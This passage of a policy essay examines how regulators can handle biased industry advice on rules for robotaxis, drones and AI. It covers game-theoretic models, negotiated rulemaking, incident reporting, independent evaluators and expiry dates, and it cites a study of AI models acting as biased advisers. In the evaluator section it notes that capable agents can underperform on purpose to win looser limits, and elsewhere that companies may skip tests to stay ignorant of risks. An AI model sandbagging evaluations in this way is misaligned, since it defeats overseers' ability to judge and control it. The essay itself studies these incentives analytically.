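Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert's decision usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless their interests conflict to an extreme degree. The European Commission's veto over the AI Act standards seems to have been worth having, but the Commission used it to enforce a definition already in the Act. Used that way, the veto was closer to a ceiling than to an open-ended veto.

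### Where real companies differ from the model

The company in the model knows the right answer, but an early deployer may not, and it may even prefer not to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies experts who must spend resources to learn the facts. An expert has little reason to spend them on a finding that it would then withhold. A company that expects an awkward test result may therefore skip the test and truthfully tell the regulator that it has no evidence of a problem.

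Dessein's conclusion can reverse when the expert chooses what to study, as in a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017). An expert that makes the decision learns only what it needs to get its own way, but one that has to persuade someone who discounts self-serving research can have a reason to study questions that matter to both sides. In those cases, taking advice works better than handing over the decision. A regulator that promises to adopt whatever a company drafts may therefore get a draft based on narrower research.

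The regulator may also not know the bias. Suppose it thinks b is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. If it offered a looser ceiling to the more public-spirited company, the other company would claim to be public-spirited too. Bergemann and colleagues show that one ceiling for everyone does at least as well as any menu of choices. Here that ceiling would be about 47 minutes, with an expected loss of 0.031, compared with 0.046 with no ceiling. If the regulator could tell the two companies apart and set each its own ceiling, its loss would fall only to 0.028. In this example, the regulator gains more from setting a firm limit than from working out a company's motives.

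The model understates how much regulators can learn from companies, because it assumes that nothing a company says can be checked. A regulator can inspect a crash record or repeat a test. People also often reveal more in laboratory versions of the game than the maximum the theory predicts, according to Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They found much the same when they had eight AI models play the expert. The AI models generally reported the true figure plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. A company's lawyers, with money at stake and years of practice, may be less forthcoming than the laboratory players or the AI models.

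The squared loss is another simplification, because it treats a rule that is too strict as exactly as bad as one that is too loose by the same amount. Where a loose rule could kill people, the regulator should weigh the two errors differently, and a bias towards loose rules does more harm. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2023) examines decisions in which extreme events are possible and finds that the case for letting the expert decide gets stronger as those events become more likely. But the expert in the paper cares only about the science, while the decision-maker is reluctant to pay for precautions. The paper compares the decision-maker to BP, which did not follow its drilling contractor's advice before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A regulated company is usually more like BP than like the expert, because it pays for the precautions.

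Companies also advise on who should have to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt its product. A weak safety minimum that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe than no minimum, because the developer can cut its own spending on safety and leave the specialists to make up the difference. A rule on the developer alone slightly improves safety. The result is theoretical, but it gives regulators a reason to be careful when a large developer suggests that its customers should carry the duties.

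### Asking someone who disagrees

A regulator that distrusts one company's advice may not gain by asking a second company. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the problem of biased advice to two experts who speak in turn. The decision-maker never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. It may even learn the whole truth if the experts debate at length and can rebut each other.

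Suppose a robotaxi company wants the time limit for clearing stalled cars to be longer than it should be, and a firefighters' union wants it to be shorter than it should be. If the company exaggerates how long its crews need, the union has a reason to point to a case where a crew arrived much sooner. If the union exaggerates the danger, the company will correct it. A second robotaxi company would have little reason to correct the first.

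So an agency may learn little more from forty company letters than from the best one, but it could learn a lot from a single letter by an informed opponent. Both of Krishna and Morgan's experts know the facts, but a union without access to the company's records may know only that its members waited a long time. Rival companies are better informed, but they may disagree only about who can enter the market, as they did in Michigan.

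An agency can also pass a company's advice through a sceptical official. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior expert through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior expert's filtering can lead the junior to reveal more, and for some levels of conflict this serves the minister better than handing over the decision. An agency might try this by having staff known for strictness summarise the industry's comments.

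### Negotiated rulemaking

In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let the president give legal force to codes that industrial associations had written for their own industries. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that this was an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) covers this history as background to negotiated rulemaking, a milder method that Congress endorsed in 1990.

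The agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which meets in public to try to agree on a proposed rule. The usual comment period follows. The committee lets industry's opponents join the early discussions and rebut what companies say while the agency is still deciding.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking mostly promised that it would save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese examined its use by all federal agencies over thirteen years and found that it had done neither better than ordinary rulemaking. Opponents challenged 6 of EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA's rules overall. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can create new things to fight about.

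Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, and agencies may have chosen to negotiate their more contentious rules. An earlier study that EPA commissioned was much more favourable, concluding that the agency had spent about half the usual time and money on analysing data and answering comments for its first seven negotiated rules. Philip Harter, an administrative law expert who had promoted the method since 1982, disputed Coglianese's findings. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), maintaining that the method's promises "remain unfulfilled". The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* also notes doubts about whether the method saves time or reduces litigation.

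Speed and lawsuits are poor measures of whether a regulator got good advice. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports a study that surveyed participants in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings. Those in negotiated rulemakings said they had learned more, rated the rules as better and were more satisfied, whether they represented business, environmental groups or government. Two-thirds of them thought they had substantially affected the outcome.

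These results support the idea that face-to-face argument brings out information. They are much weaker evidence that the public got better rules, because committee members can be satisfied with a rule that is bad for everyone else. EPA also helped pay for the research, and the participants were judging a process in which they had invested a lot of time. They rated it more highly when they thought the rule benefited their own organisation, although this did not explain all of their satisfaction.

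Negotiation doesn't appear to have changed the balance of power much. Participants in both negotiated and ordinary rulemaking named EPA and big business as the most influential parties. Those in negotiated rulemaking were slightly more likely to see environmental groups as unduly influential. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation might allow partial capture, but no more than ordinary rulemaking does. For someone worried about companies writing their own rules, this is good evidence that a well-run committee does no extra harm, but weak evidence that it helps.

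The main drawback is the time it takes to participate, which is hardest on small organisations. Environmental groups found it harder than large companies did to decide whether to take part, and poorer groups said they lacked the resources that the other parties had.

### Paying opponents to take part

Public funding for consumer and civil-society seats is meant to fix that shortage. It addresses the problem, in Krishna and Morgan's model, of hearing only from experts biased in the same direction. It also costs little compared with what is at stake. The EU's yearly grant to the European Trade Union Confederation for standards work is probably less than a few full-time engineers would cost a technology company.

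Nobody seems to have tested whether paying for poorer groups to take part changes the rules. The closest evidence, in Freeman and Langbein's article, is mixed. Poorer groups clearly felt their lack of resources, which suggests that money would help them take part. But richer parties' greater resources did not appear to give them undue influence over the outcome, so more money for poorer groups might not have changed the rules much. That finding depends on what participants believed about one another's influence, and it covers only groups that managed to take part.

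The consumer organisation ANEC, which has EU support, contributed to the AI Act's quality standard. But the Commission had already rejected the text that large companies preferred, so it is unclear how much ANEC influenced the result.

Paying for a group's seat on a committee is unlikely to help much if the group cannot see the evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had a seat on the FAA's drone committee but could not always tell when a technical discussion involved a policy choice. Money to hire an engineer and a right to see the companies' data would bring such a group closer to the informed opponent in the model. Companies would object that rivals or journalists might obtain their secrets, so the regulator would also have to impose confidentiality rules.

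### Publishing early contacts

If an agency publishes the drafts companies send it and a log of its early meetings, opponents can respond before the agency settles on a proposal, and researchers can later compare that proposal with what companies asked for.

Disclosure takes some agency staff time. It may also make conversations less useful, since an engineer who would describe a near miss by phone may not put it in a public file. A company that wants privacy can raise the matter before the log begins, or ask a trade association or a friendly legislator to raise it.

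Good evidence shows that logs help outsiders detect unequal access, but there is little evidence that they reduce it. Researchers know from EPA's logs that industry dominated the early discussions of the air-toxics rules, but the logs did not prevent this. No study compares similar rules with and without a log, so access might have been even more unequal without them.

A list of meetings is also much less informative than the documents exchanged. One company gave EPA a 300-page draft regulation, which a log might record as a single delivery. If agencies published such drafts with their proposed rules, anyone could check how much of the text the agency had kept.

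### Compulsory incident data

A regulator with its own information depends less on advice. In the example of the stalled cars, suppose incident reports tell the regulator which half-hour range contains the right limit. Its loss from choosing the midpoint of that range would be

0.5² / 12 ≈ 0.021,

or about a quarter of its loss from guessing blind. That is also much better than letting the company with b = 0.3 decide, with or without a ceiling. But with b = 0.05, the regulator would have to narrow the range to about 10 minutes before it could do as well alone as by adopting the company's rule. Data are therefore most valuable when the regulator has good reason to distrust the company.

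Compulsory reporting also makes it harder for a company to remain ignorant of obvious harms, such as one of its cars hitting someone. It works less well for dangers that nobody sees without looking for them, including many risks from AI models, because a company can decide not to run the test. For those risks, a rule would have to require the company to run the test and report the result.

NHTSA's crash reports are the best test among the cases here. They have led to recalls, though some of those might have happened anyway. Such reports take up companies' time and can mislead the public. A list of crashes that omits miles driven can make the largest fleet look the most dangerous.

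### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator can check claims that neither incident data nor an opponent can settle, such as whether a safety case is convincing. In a model by Bergemann and colleagues, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Similarly, a company can withhold a bad result, but it should not be able to fake a pass on a properly run test.

A regulator might give more freedom to companies whose products pass harder tests. According to the model, this works well if the most capable agents are also the least biased. If the most capable are the most biased, they can underperform on purpose to get the looser treatment meant for weaker agents, and the designer does best by giving every agent the same limits. For companies, this means that passing a hard test justifies lighter oversight only if the companies able to pass it also tend to want what the public wants. A large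 early deployer might have the best engineers and also the most to gain from a weak rule.

There is little practical evidence on outside evaluation, and nobody has yet shown that companies with outside evaluators run less risk than those without. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP before any independent assessor had started work. METR's reviews exposed weak reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic had volunteered for them and kept some control over what METR could publish. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

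Boeing's own employees checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and the case is a warning about evaluators who are not independent enough. A regulator can avoid the worst conflicts of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. That would cost more than letting each company hire its own, and the regulator would still have to find people who understand the technology and don't hope to work for the companies that make it.

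### Expiry dates

In the basic model the regulator decides once, but a real rule applies every year until somebody changes it. Suppose a regulator adopts the rule of the company with b = 0.3 and keeps it for ten years, losing 0.09 each year. The total is 0.9. If the rule instead expires after two years, and by then incident reports have narrowed the right limit to a half-hour range, the total is

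2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.021 ≈ 0.35.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the data. The expiry date achieves little if the regulator learns nothing in the two years or simply renews the rule.

An expiry date can help keep a rule from becoming entrenched, because somebody has to make the case for it again before it can continue. But it also creates uncertainty for companies that must plan products years ahead, more work for the agency, and another round of lobbying in which the best-funded side has its usual advantages. The deadline can also be waived when it arrives, as happened with the 737 MAX and the deadline for modern cockpit warnings.

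Researchers have tested expiry dates less than the other safeguards here, at least for early rules on new technology. Their effect probably depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Companies can escape a safety requirement they dislike by stalling until it expires, but a company whose exemption expires has to come back with evidence, as Zoox will in 2028 unless NHTSA has changed the underlying standards by then.
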